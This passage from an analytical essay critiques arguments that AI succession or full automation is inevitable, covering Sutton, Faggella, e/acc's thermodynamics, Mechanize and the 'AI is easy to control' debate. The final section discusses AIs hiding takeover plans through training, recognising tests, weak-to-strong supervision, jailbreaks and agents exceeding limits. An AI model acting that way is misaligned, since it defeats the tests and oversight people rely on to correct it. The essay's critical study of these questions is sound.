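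Sutton made a more suggestive remark in the same conversation when, looking back over the history of AI, he said that the success of simple, general methods was "not surprising to me because I was always hoping or rooting for" them. Taken literally, this means he expected the methods to succeed because he hoped they would. But he was talking about programming methods, and those methods did succeed. He may also have meant only that he had backed them for good reasons.

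Sutton's timelines offer evidence both for and against motivated reasoning. He thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a dead end, but if he simply wanted superintelligence soon, it would have been convenient to believe in them. However, he also has a rival approach to promote. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton has founded a laboratory to build AI that learns in real time.

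### Whether the welcome survives without the forecast

Part of Sutton's case would still apply if people could prevent succession easily and without harming anyone. He told the Wall Street Journal essayist that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their extinction would be "OK". That conclusion depends on a claim about what is best, not on succession being inevitable. He has long held a similar view. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes him asking in 2015 whether it is so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life, and later saying that consciousness can go on "without meat humans".

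The four cosmic stages are a weaker argument on their own, because a later stage isn't better merely because it comes later. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) accuses Sutton and others of confusing evolution with goodness. He adds that even by their own cosmic standards they have little reason to hurry, since slowing down would lose at worst a few colonised galaxies a year. Someone could therefore share Sutton's hopes for the universe and still want AI development to go slowly.

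Sutton also values designed minds because their designers understand them. But the minds he wants to build would learn almost everything from experience. He said at MIT in May 2026 that the core of such a system might fit in five pages of code, and that the agent would set problems for itself. Engineers could understand all of that code and still have very little idea what goals the agent had acquired. In this respect the agent would be much like a child, so the supposed advantage of design over replication would be small.

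Humanity's poor record supports succession only if AI would do better. An essay in Forethought's newsletter makes this comparison, arguing that handing over to AIs that pursue the good need only be better than the alternative, since the future is likely to fall far short of its potential anyway. It also suggests a deal in which present human values would govern our region of space while AIs pursued the good in distant ones. This argument assumes that the AIs would pursue the good, but not that succession is inevitable. Sutton says little about why they would pursue it, beyond hoping that they will learn to cooperate in a world that rewards cooperation.

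Sutton's forecast makes it harder to justify welcoming AI succession. According to the fourth step, AIs will gain power because they are the most intelligent beings. Nothing in that process favours AIs that are conscious, kind, or better than humans at running a planet. If people can't influence the outcome, they can't ensure that their successors have the qualities for which Sutton would welcome them. Yoshua Bengio, another winner of the Turing Award, described what Sutton and Page want as playing dice.

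Without the claim that succession is inevitable, Sutton has a respectable argument that succession by the right sort of AI could be good, but no argument for embracing whichever sort arrives.

### "In which case it should be embraced"

On 10 February 2026, Sutton gave a talk at a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the abstract of *The future of AI* (2026), he wrote that one can view AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", "in which case it should be embraced", and he called for people to do so with pride, courage and a sense of adventure.

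This looks like a clear case of is–ought slippage. With the words "in which case", Sutton derives the embrace from the description, whose most striking word is "inevitable". To get from "inevitable" to "should", he needs the doubtful premise from the five-step sequence, that people should welcome whatever is bound to happen. The talk's other political point was that people should avoid centralised control of AI, so a listener could easily conclude that resistance is futile and therefore wrong.

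On a more generous reading, Sutton was condensing a longer argument into one sentence of an abstract. Five months earlier he had given Patel a fuller account, which included stars and planets, of why he thinks succession is good. In that account he first called succession inevitable and then asked separately how people should feel about it.

One way to decide is to remove each phrase in turn. Without "inevitable", the recommendation would be to embrace AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, which is recognisably Sutton's view. Without "the next big step", it would be to take pride in AI because it is inevitable, and hardly anyone takes pride in something for that reason. Courage is a sensible response to something frightening and unavoidable, but pride and a sense of adventure require AI to be an achievement, and the claim about the universe's development is what makes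 it one.

So Sutton is compressing his argument, not slipping from "inevitable" to "good". The short version still does some harm, because it leaves out the premise that most needs defending, that a further stage in the universe's development is an improvement. Readers who don't know the longer version will naturally assume he infers "good" from "inevitable".

Other people make the same forecast without welcoming it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who thinks that nobody can now stop superintelligence and that it will permanently disempower humanity. He called this "not my preferred outcome", though better than everyone dying. *Why I am not a successionist* similarly accepts that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy AI successor, but rejects the idea that people should choose a successor because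 it would be better than they are.

Sutton's conduct suggests that he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. In a 2025 speech in Edmonton he criticised letters calling for a pause, attempts to align AI with people's goals, and limits on computing power. In Singapore he urged people to resist calls for centralised control, because a central authority might become authoritarian or create "sclerotic friction". He can oppose control that would fail without contradicting himself, since a failed attempt could still do harm. But if regulation can create friction that slows AI, regulators partly determine how soon succession comes.

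### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who organised the New York symposium on AI succession, agrees with Sutton that humanity need not be the endpoint. At the symposium he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame further, and have experiences and forms of value that humans can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't people let it? According to Vox, he thought it silly to tie all moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". His argument is experiential successionism, and it does not depend on succession being inevitable.

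Faggella asks people which successor would be "worthy" enough to allow, whereas Sutton asks them to give up the feeling that the future must go their way. An AI that was brilliant at gaining resources would pass Sutton's fourth step, but it would fail Faggella's test if it had no experiences. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts Faggella among the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but notes that he remains open to digital species replacing humanity. Wright's interview with him for *AI After Us* (2026) covered the traits of a worthy successor and the succession scenarios to avoid.

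Avoiding a scenario requires some power over what happens. Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, has a series on governing AGI. In *Dean Xue Lan*, he interviewed a Chinese public policy scholar about international coordination before AGI arrives. This is only modest evidence of his own views, since interviewers often disagree with their guests, and it doesn't establish that he wants to slow AI down. Still, someone who thought governance was hopeless would be an odd person to make such a series. The podcast's stated purpose is to ask how people can ensure a good trajectory for future life, which assumes that they can affect it.

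Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella as saying that humans have a moral duty to give rise to a superior species and then step aside. If humans do have this duty, then until the handover they would need to be able to stop AI systems in order to reject unworthy candidates, and would probably need enough control to test candidates safely. They would have neither ability after the handover.

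Someone who wants only a worthy successor may therefore have more reason to slow AI development than someone who expects AI to remain a useful tool. Suppose that one in ten of the superintelligences that companies might build would be worthy, and that twenty years of research would let people tell which. Faggella's values would then favour waiting, since handing over early would carry a nine-in-ten chance of permanently losing what he wants to preserve. Testing for worthiness would be hard, because there is not yet an agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious, and a machine that sought power would have good reason to appear conscious.

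## Effective accelerationism and Mechanize on inevitable progress

Accelerationists, who think AI development should go faster, often argue, as Sutton does, that a force larger than any human decision is driving it. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement, say that force is thermodynamics. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, say it is economic competition. Both groups then ask people to help bring about something that they say is likely or certain to happen anyway.

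### The thermodynamic argument

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing and AI at Google, launched effective accelerationism (e/acc) under the name Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the tweet announcing it to May 2022. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* introduces it as a counterforce to the "degrowth and doomer movements". In July 2022 Verdon posted *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which sets out the reasoning behind e/acc as a list of points.

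According to the list, life began through dissipative adaptation, a process proposed by the physicist Jeremy England in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy (roughly, disorder). He treats evolution as a special case of this process and intelligence as a faster version of it. In his account, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that distributes them. One goal of e/acc is to help speed up the whole process.

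### What England's physics shows

England built on a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. When a billiard ball rolls to a stop, friction turns its motion into heat. In principle the film could run backwards, with the atoms of the cloth all pushing together to set the ball moving, but nobody has ever seen it happen. Crooks's equation gives the odds:

P(forwards) ÷ P(backwards) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy that the released heat adds to the surroundings, in suitable units. If ΔS is 10, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. For a billiard ball, ΔS is many orders of magnitude larger.

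This equation compares a process only with its own reverse. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used it to compare two different outcomes, A and B, that a system might reach from the same starting point. With some simplifying assumptions, they obtained:

ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)) = Δln Ω + Δln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B. The symbols stand for the following:

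- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome. Disordered outcomes have more of them.
- R is the chance of going back to the start in the same amount of time. It is high when only low barriers separate the outcome from the start, so it measures how easy the outcome is to reach.
- Ψ is the average entropy that the system adds to its surroundings, by releasing heat, on the way to the outcome.
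- Φ measures how much that release varies from one occasion to the next.

In dissipative adaptation, if two outcomes are equally disordered and equally easy to reach, the more likely one is the one whose history released more heat, more reliably. A system continually driven by an outside force can release more heat by absorbing more work from that force. Some arrangements of matter absorb it much better than others, just as a child on a swing goes higher when the pushes match the swing's rhythm. A driven system may therefore come to look designed for its surroundings, without any reproduction or natural selection.

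Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three positions in a row. The particle must cross a barrier to move left or right, and if the barriers are equal, it goes each way equally often. They then make the energy of the left-hand position and the barrier beside it rise and fall together. When both are low, the particle easily hops left and drops to a lower energy, releasing heat. If the right-hand barrier is ten times the thermal energy, a hop to the left is at that moment about 150 times as likely as a hop to the right. The favoured move is the one that releases heat, as the theory predicts. But the physicists had to design the set-up so that the particle was equally likely to return from either side, a condition that doesn't usually hold in nature.

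When the other terms differ, they can outweigh the heat. Suppose outcome A releases enough extra heat to add 5 to the right-hand side of the equation, but is so hard to reach that its R is 3,000 times smaller than outcome B's, which subtracts 8. If Ω and Φ are the same for both outcomes, the total is −3, so A is about 20 times less likely than B despite releasing more heat.

Predicting which way the balance tips requires knowing R, and Perunov and colleagues admit that this means knowing the rates of all the transitions the system can make. They remark that one might as well run a full simulation. Averaging is also difficult because extremely rare paths can dominate the result. They avoid this problem by considering only likely paths, but still have to estimate the chance of reversing those. Marsland and England (2017), in *Limits of Predictions in Thermodynamic Systems*, again listed dependence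 on "unobservably rare trajectories" as a limit on what such theorems can predict. They also recalled that physicists in the mid-twentieth century had hoped to build a general theory on Ilya Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production, until counterexamples showed how narrowly it applied.

Even where heat does decide the outcome, what matters is the heat released while the structure forms, and the finished structure need not be good at capturing energy. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), which calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial", cites a simulation by England and two colleagues in which the chemicals ended up absorbing less work than before. England made the same point in 2015, writing that the likeliest result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A reader quotes the passage in a comment on *The predictive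 power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay about e/acc's use of his theory. Verdon's claim that the universe favours matter that captures ever more energy therefore goes beyond the theory he cites for it.

England's work on reproduction doesn't fill the gap. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) gives his formula for the maximum rate at which something can copy itself, which rises with the heat it releases. A higher maximum allows faster copying but doesn't cause it. Physicists also have not settled the broader idea, which *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls a hypothesis.

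Verdon also applies the theory to the universe, which doesn't meet the theory's conditions. The theory covers a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside force does work on it, such as a dish of bacteria in a warm bath under a lamp. As *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out, nothing outside the universe is known to do work on it. The Earth does meet the conditions, since sunlight does work on it, but sunlight turns into heat whether it lands on a forest or on bare rock. Mercury receives roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth and has no life.

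If the aim were to produce entropy, life would be a poor way to do it, because black holes contain vastly more entropy than stars and planets do. The same essay describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the energy of the Milky Way and one day prevents two black holes from merging near an inhabited system. Preventing that merger would avert more entropy than the civilisation could produce in three trillion years.

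A reader of the essay objects that the theory might still favour complex structures in some smaller system, if its boundaries are drawn in the right place. This may well be true, because life did arise on at least one planet. But it shows only that life is likely where conditions suit it. Verdon gets from there to markets, companies and superintelligent machines by analogy, and he offers no calculation that includes any of them.

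### From what the universe favours to what people should do

Verdon writes that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" by leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations. Even if this bias exists, his conclusion depends on the premise that people should promote whatever thermodynamics favours, which hardly anyone accepts. Towns, for example, paint steel bridges to protect them from rust, even though thermodynamics favours rusting.

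Verdon's values support acceleration better than his forecast does. He wants the "light of consciousness/intelligence" to spread to the stars, which he thinks will require it to move into non-biological bodies, and he says that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. These are successionist values, and they give him a reason to want faster AI development regardless of what England's equations imply. Like Sutton, he could therefore drop the forecast and keep the recommendation. But unlike Sutton, he presents the forecast as something to obey, and read that way, his argument clearly infers an "ought" from an "is".

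He also uses the physics to argue that there is "no need to worry" about the kind of successor that would fail Faggella's test, one that gains power but feels nothing. He says such "zombie" intelligences will be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage compared with conscious ones. If so, the strongest successor would also be a worthy one, and people could support whichever successor won without checking whether it was worthy. He gives no evidence for this disadvantage. England's equation has no term for consciousness, and a chess program that presumably feels nothing beats every human player.

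*Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* includes a reading of e/acc in which Verdon doubts that AI will bring about a world with less consciousness, because such a world would have less value and markets don't throw value away. If "value" means moral worth, the argument is an inference from "this would be bad" to "this won't happen." If it means market value, somebody has to keep paying for consciousness, and it isn't clear who would once machines own most of the money.

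Verdon's confidence about zombies fits desirability bias well, since a movement that wants to speed up AI needs its successors to be conscious. But it could equally come from the general trust in evolution and markets he shows throughout the list. To tell which, we would need to know whether he trusts evolution and markets as much when he dislikes the result.

### Why a favoured process needs help

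Joining a movement to assist the universe seems odd, but Verdon can answer that he claims only a bias, and that people can still help bring about an outcome that was already likely. He evidently thinks they can also get in the way, since he says that too much regulation "slows down progress" and that trying to hold civilisation still is a recipe for catastrophic failure.

But if the bias is weak enough for a few thousand enthusiasts to make a difference, opponents can make one too, and if it is strong enough to defeat the opponents, the enthusiasts' efforts are unnecessary. Some people inspired by the movement make the stronger claim. One of them, the Madrid-based founder of an AI start-up, told Sifted, "You can't stop the creation of more powerful models, regardless of regulation." Verdon's own list doesn't claim this, and its complaints about regulation would make less sense if it did.

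His argument against "top-down control" is about governments. He says that officials rely on models of society that are too simple, that they never have complete information, that information decays as it travels up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top spreads down. He adds that even a state that watched everyone would fail, because human language can't capture so complex a system. All of this might be true without affecting whether AI can be controlled, since an engineer could easily switch off a robot even if governments were very bad at planning economies.

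It also doesn't establish much about whether AI development can be stopped. Directing a whole civilisation towards a goal requires far more knowledge than preventing one activity. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without a reliable model of the world economy.

Verdon also uses biology to argue that people should be free to experiment. By his summary of a theorem of Ronald Fisher's, the average fitness of a population changes faster when its members vary more in fitness. Free experimentation works well for restaurants, because the bad ones close and the city ends up with better food, but it works less well when an experiment could kill everybody, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

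### Mechanize's case that automation is inevitable

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), three founders of Mechanize, argue without physics of this kind that AI that fully replaces human workers will come because it will be more useful than AI that only helps them. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They think people will invent much the same things in much the same order, whatever they choose now.

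Barnett and colleagues first cite inventions that different people made at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process still used to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought such independent discoveries were the normal pattern in science. They add that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 finished training only about two years after enough computing power for it became available.

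Barnett and colleagues then compare whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigation, cities on street grids, the concept of zero, currency, monarchs, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

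Barnett and colleagues think government restrictions on technologies have lasted only where people could do without the technology. Countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, as did Britain to keep its industrial machinery at home and the United States to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but say that its advantages would take decades or centuries to arrive and that only one generation has passed since it became feasible.

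All this concerns whether technological development can be stopped. When they write that "we do not control our technological trajectory", they mean that societies can't choose their technologies. They don't address the separate question of whether a house-cleaning robot will obey its owner.

### Testing the historical evidence

The simultaneous inventions are good evidence that an individual inventor is often replaceable, since Gray would have given humanity the telephone if Bell hadn't. They are much weaker evidence about what a government could do, because Bell and Gray both lived in a country that let them work on telephones and offered to reward them with a patent. The evidence also leaves out anything that nobody invented, including any useful machines that people could have built in 1700 and never did.

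Luke Drago gives some partial examples in *Technocalvinism*. The Aztecs had wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas, which they loaded with packs. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything comparable for well over a thousand years. The Romans made exceptionally durable concrete, but their successors forgot how to make it.

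The Spanish brought wheels to Mexico, so their use there today, which Barnett and colleagues could cite in reply, shows only that a useful invention spreads once someone has it. Drago complains that a theory that sets no time limit is unfalsifiable. He is right about the version in which every technology arrives eventually. But Barnett and colleagues also make some claims that evidence could refute. One is that inventions quickly follow once their prerequisites are in place, and the Greek device and the Aztec toys count against it.

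The comparison of the Aztecs and the Spanish also depends on which features one counts. Both societies had streets, taxes and kings, which suggests convergence, but only the Spanish had ocean-going ships, and that difference would have struck an Aztec in 1521 more than the similarities. Even if every civilisation must end up with advanced AI, people could still care a great deal about the features that vary, such as who owns it and whether it does what they ask.

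Barnett and colleagues' strongest claim is that nobody can prevent a technology that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", which is narrower than their image of a stream in a valley suggests. Drago objects that this claim too is unfalsifiable, because Barnett and colleagues can say of any technology people gave up that its advantages weren't overwhelming. The objection would be fair if they judged the advantages afterwards, but one could estimate before a ban how large and how quick a technology's advantages would be, and then see whether the ban held. They do roughly this for cloning, although they already knew the result.

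Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons part of the "true test", and the result is mixed. Nobody prevented their invention, but about 80 years later only nine countries have them. South Africa built some and dismantled them, and the world has far fewer than at the height of the Cold War. Many countries that could have afforded this overwhelming military advantage have gone without it. This record is not comforting if one reckless user of a technology is enough to ruin everyone. But it doesn't show that every country that holds back will "quickly fall far behind", which is what Barnett and colleagues predict for AI.

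Their examples of failed bans also look less typical beside some bans that worked for a long time. China kept silk-making secret from the West for centuries, although silk was enormously profitable. Secrets were easier to keep then, but silkworms are easier to smuggle than the buildings full of specialised chips on which companies train advanced AI.

They also treat rivalry between countries and companies as permanent, though people could build institutions that coordinate better. International institutions tend to be slow, so anyone who relies on this possibility has to explain why it would happen before AI transforms the economy. But the possibility still matters, because their claim is about what humanity will do whatever it chooses, and it might choose to improve its institutions.

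### A slower route or a different one

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, but they think we can learn little from a single generation without human cloning. Yet the example illustrates that a delay can last a generation, and a delay doesn't have to be permanent to be valuable. People who want time to make AI safe would consider a delay that long a major success.

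*Water Above the Ocean* takes up the comparison with a stream. It was written by a self-described technodeterminist, someone who thinks that how a society produces things largely determines what it is like. The essay points out that some water is in lakes rather than in the sea, and some has been frozen for a million years. The Amish have likewise resisted much modern technology. The essay's best example is the British Empire. Perhaps Britain was always going to lose its colonies, but how it lost them mattered a great deal to the people living there. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

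Drago argues that people can also change the outcome by inventing a substitute. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with coal. Governments and investors paid for it anyway because they disliked coal's effect on the climate, and it became cheap as manufacturers made more of it. Barnett and colleagues would say that energy is the kind of field where people have alternatives, but Drago's point is that people created this alternative on purpose. He wants people to do the same for AI by developing systems that make human workers more productive, so that companies have less reason to replace those workers.

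This might not work. Barnett and colleagues argue that someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is a powerful argument if robots become cheap and reliable, and Drago doesn't fully answer it. He says that tools for workers could improve faster because they have more customers, but also that those customers will lose their buying power if automation gets too far ahead. He admits that he can't guarantee success. He has shown that another outcome is possible, which refutes the claim that full automation is inevitable but not the claim that it is likely.

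### Whether automation is desirable

Barnett and colleagues argue separately that full automation is coming and that it is good. They allow that a reader who accepts inevitability might still want to delay full automation, and reply that the benefits will "likely far exceed the costs". They name material abundance, medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, an end to chronic pain, and pleasures beyond anything people feel today. They therefore avoid the slip from is to ought that Verdon makes when he asks people to follow the will of the universe.

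Even so, the inevitability claim makes Barnett and colleagues' case for the desirability of full automation look easier than it is. Suppose full automation has a one-in-ten chance of leaving most people destitute, regardless of when it happens. If it is bound to come, delaying it from 2035 to 2045 would barely change the danger and would postpone the cures. If people could choose a different kind of AI, the whole danger would count against choosing full automation. A reader who rejects inevitability therefore needs an argument that full automation is better than the alternatives, but Barnett and colleagues compare it only with the same automation arriving later.

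Such a reader would also want to know the downsides. Barnett and colleagues mention that some people want to keep human labour relevant, but they don't discuss lost wages, loss of political power or the chance that AI systems will escape control. *Water Above the Ocean* objects that the case for a good outcome is "a paragraph and a half" of possibilities with no evidence. Some of the benefits might not require full automation. Drago suggests AI systems that are superhuman in one narrow field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. If systems like that could find most of the cures, the cures would be a reason to build them but only a weak reason to replace every worker.

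Barnett has said more about the downsides elsewhere. Drago quotes an article from earlier in 2025 in which Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within a century. Such a fall would not necessarily impoverish people, since they could live comfortably on investments or government payments. In a separate post, Mechanize argued that they would, because governments already redistribute a great deal of money. Drago answers that governments do so partly because they need their citizens to work. In many countries that depend on oil, rulers have grown rich while ordinary people have not. Barnett himself had warned that humans might one day lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution.

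Barnett has also given a fuller defence of acceleration that doesn't depend on AI being inevitable. He thinks faster AI will save billions of lives, that a violent takeover by AI is unlikely, and that a pause would not make it much less likely. Even if a pause did help, he thinks the risk is small enough to accept for the sake of the lives saved. He also holds a view about values that the Mechanize essay leaves out. He believes that if humans willingly transfer power to AIs by legal and economic means, the result will probably be good, or at least not bad. This is a form of AI succession, and many readers who welcome the prospect of medical cures would want to know that they might be agreeing to it.

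So the Mechanize essay alone should not persuade someone who rejects its claim of inevitability. Barnett's fuller argument might persuade them if they share his estimates of the risk and his willingness to let AIs take charge.

### What the founders have to gain

The Mechanize essay ends by asking, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?", and says the company is hiring software engineers. Drago finds this self-defeating, because nobody who truly believed a cause was inevitable would need to do anything for it. He notes that Marx wrote a pamphlet to bring about a revolution he considered a law of history, and that Calvin kept preaching to people whose fate he thought God had already settled.

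This argument is too hasty, because Barnett and colleagues say that people can affect when full automation comes, and a company that wants it sooner needs engineers. But engineers can also decline, and some would be hard to replace. Drago notes that Meta reportedly raised an offer to one AI researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion before he accepted, which is more than a company would pay for someone it could easily replace.

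The advertisement does show that the founders gain if talented people believe them. A programmer who thinks automation is a bad idea may still take the job if convinced it is coming regardless, so it helps Mechanize to argue that automation is inevitable. A company is unlikely to publish an essay concluding that engineers should not join it. Readers therefore have reason to expect such essays to favour the company, and to look for the counterevidence the essays omit.

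It is harder to show that the founders' interest shaped their beliefs. They may have founded the company because they already thought full automation was inevitable and good. There is some support for this in Barnett's record, since he wrote in 2023, before Mechanize existed, that a peaceful AI takeover would be good. But that year he also described a future he called somewhat likely and "very bad", in which humans gradually hand all real power to AIs, whose values then drift until the AIs stop listening to humans. He put its probability at no more than 50%, mainly because people might use AI to foresee the problem and avoid it. The Mechanize essay includes neither this warning nor the hope that people could steer away from such an outcome.

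Someone looking for motivated reasoning could say that Barnett's doubts vanished once he had a company to run. Jan Kulveit's explanation of successionism might apply here. Barnett says he chose his words badly in 2023 and meant to condemn only violent takeovers, though he agrees that some of his views have changed. The two comments from that year are consistent with either explanation. It would help to know when he changed his mind about what people can prevent, and which arguments persuaded him.

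The critics and the other accelerationists have interests too. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI systems loyal to individual users, so he gains if people believe that alternatives to full automation can succeed. He ends by urging talented people to build them. Verdon started Extropic, a computer hardware company whose prospects would presumably suffer if governments restricted AI. People on both sides of the debate over whether AI can be stopped have something to sell, so that alone doesn't refute either view.

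## The forecast that AI will be easy to control

Unlike Sutton and Verdon, who look forward to successors, some people want rapid AI progress because they expect humans to stay in charge. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a technical case for this forecast in "AI is easy to control", an essay from late 2023, when the most capable AI systems were chatbots such as GPT-4. They put the risk of a catastrophic AI takeover at 1%, according to AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes is much more pessimistic, though he finds many of their arguments plausible for AI that resembles today's chatbots.

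### Changing a mind from the inside

Belrose and Pope compare training an AI with raising a child. Parents and schools can influence a child only through rewards, punishments and examples, because nobody can adjust the individual connections in a brain. A developer can read and change every one of the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what a neural network does. Developers usually change them by gradient descent. They score the network's output, calculate how a tiny change to each weight would affect the score, move every weight slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeat this a vast number of times. Belrose and Pope argue that if the crude methods available to parents and schools turn most children into reasonably decent adults, much more precise methods should work better on AIs.

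Nate Soares replied in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* that having the weights is very different from understanding what goes on inside the network. Pope objected, with some justification, that Soares had misread the claim, since gradient descent doesn't require understanding. A developer can train a chatbot to stop insulting people without knowing which weights produce the insults. But understanding matters when she wants to know what else the training did. Byrnes notes that a satisfying explanation of why a language model reliably answers "apple" and not "banana" might take decades of work, whereas an aircraft's designers could probably explain quickly why it pitches left in thin air. Developers therefore have great power over behaviour they can see and much less over behaviour they haven't seen yet.

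Byrnes also doubts that parents deserve the credit for decent adults, because he thinks evolution gave children drives that make them want to fit in and be kind. In a later post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he traces these drives to a hypothesised circuit in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. Another critical reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, imagines an alien child born to care about sorting pebbles. Rewards might teach it English without making it care any less about pebbles. If this is right, the success of child-rearing is poor evidence about AIs, which don't inherit human drives. Developers would still have better tools than parents do, but Belrose and Pope could no longer use child-rearing as evidence that even bad tools usually work.

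They are also optimistic because they think human values must be fairly simple if children can learn them within a few years, and because language models can already judge complicated actions morally. *Some quick thoughts* answers that knowing what people want isn't the same as caring about it. A successful con man knows what his victims value. But developers also reward AIs for behaving well, not just for describing good behaviour. It is still uncertain whether an AI would keep behaving well once it had more to gain from behaving badly.

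### Hidden plans and repeated tests

An AI might behave well in training because it is waiting for a chance to take over. Belrose and Pope think gradient descent would remove such a plan, because the parts of the network used for plotting could be used to improve the score instead. Suppose a clerk spends an hour a day planning to rob his employer. A manager who could rewire his brain for maximum output would make him spend that hour working, even if she never found out about the plan.

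*Some quick thoughts* objects that a capable AI with almost any goal would see that it needs a high score for now. Gradient descent would then make it better at scoring highly and leave its goal unchanged. In the example, this clerk spends no time on the robbery and works hard because he wants a promotion that comes with a key to the safe. His output gives the manager no reason to change him. Pope had argued earlier in 2023 that training favours networks that solve a task in as few steps as possible. An AI that works out each time why obedience serves its secret goal takes more steps than one that simply obeys. Whether this protects anyone depends on how much computation the extra steps add, which might be very little for an AI that does long chains of reasoning anyway.

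If training doesn't remove a hidden plan, testing might reveal it. Belrose and Pope point out that researchers can put an AI in simulated situations, wipe its memory and repeat the experiment, which psychologists can't do with people. *Some quick thoughts* predicted that a smart enough AI would recognise a simulation. Two years later, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reported that signs of situational awareness had jumped in the company's new model, Sonnet 4.5. A model has situational awareness if it knows what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether someone is testing it. Clark wrote that the model sometimes seemed to act as though it were aware of being a tool.

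An AI that recognises a test may have nothing to hide, but its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This premise of the essay therefore looks less secure than it did in 2023. Developers can still look for signs of recognition inside the network and try to suppress them, which is the kind of advantage over psychologists that Belrose and Pope had in mind. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted outside their limits, are more direct evidence about the forecast.

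Byrnes thinks the most powerful future AI will learn continuously, as a brain does, rather than work like a language model. Its weights would change whenever it solved a problem or read something new, so within days it would no longer be the same AI that developers had tested. Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to agree in advance to disavow their essay if AI turned out this way. Belrose refused, saying that the arguments hold for any AI whose weights developers adjust directly, and that researchers can include the learning in their experiments by letting the AI learn for a while in different settings and observing what happens.

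Her answer works for AI that learns similar things wherever it is used, but less well for AI that learns from years of dealing with customers and rivals, because no laboratory can reproduce that experience in advance. Byrnes's question has practical relevance because Sutton's laboratory is working on AI that learns in real time.

### From a controllable system to a 1% risk

The essay counts jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its developer's rules, as a method of controlling AI, because a jailbroken chatbot is doing what somebody asked. Critics often cite jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control. Pope compared the contest between developers and users to a game of ping-pong, in which nobody would conclude that the ball has a mysterious tendency to reverse direction. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a jailbroken AI is rebelling, but jailbreaks are still a problem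 for a developer who has promised that her chatbot won't help anyone make a nerve agent.

Belrose and Pope also expect control to last as AI improves, because each generation of controllable AIs can help people control the next. *Some quick thoughts* replies that this assumes a weaker system can supervise a stronger one. Even if it usually can, a 99% chance of success with each new generation leaves only an 82% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row (0.99^20). Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a success rate of about 99.95% per generation. But this calculation applies only to failures that nobody catches in time, because developers who notice a problem can go back to the previous generation and try again.

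Byrnes's main objection would hold even if control were technically easy, because some people won't use a working control method. They may want an AI that relentlessly pursues profit or military victory, or they may trust a safeguard that doesn't work. A few want AI to replace humanity, and others just want to see what happens.

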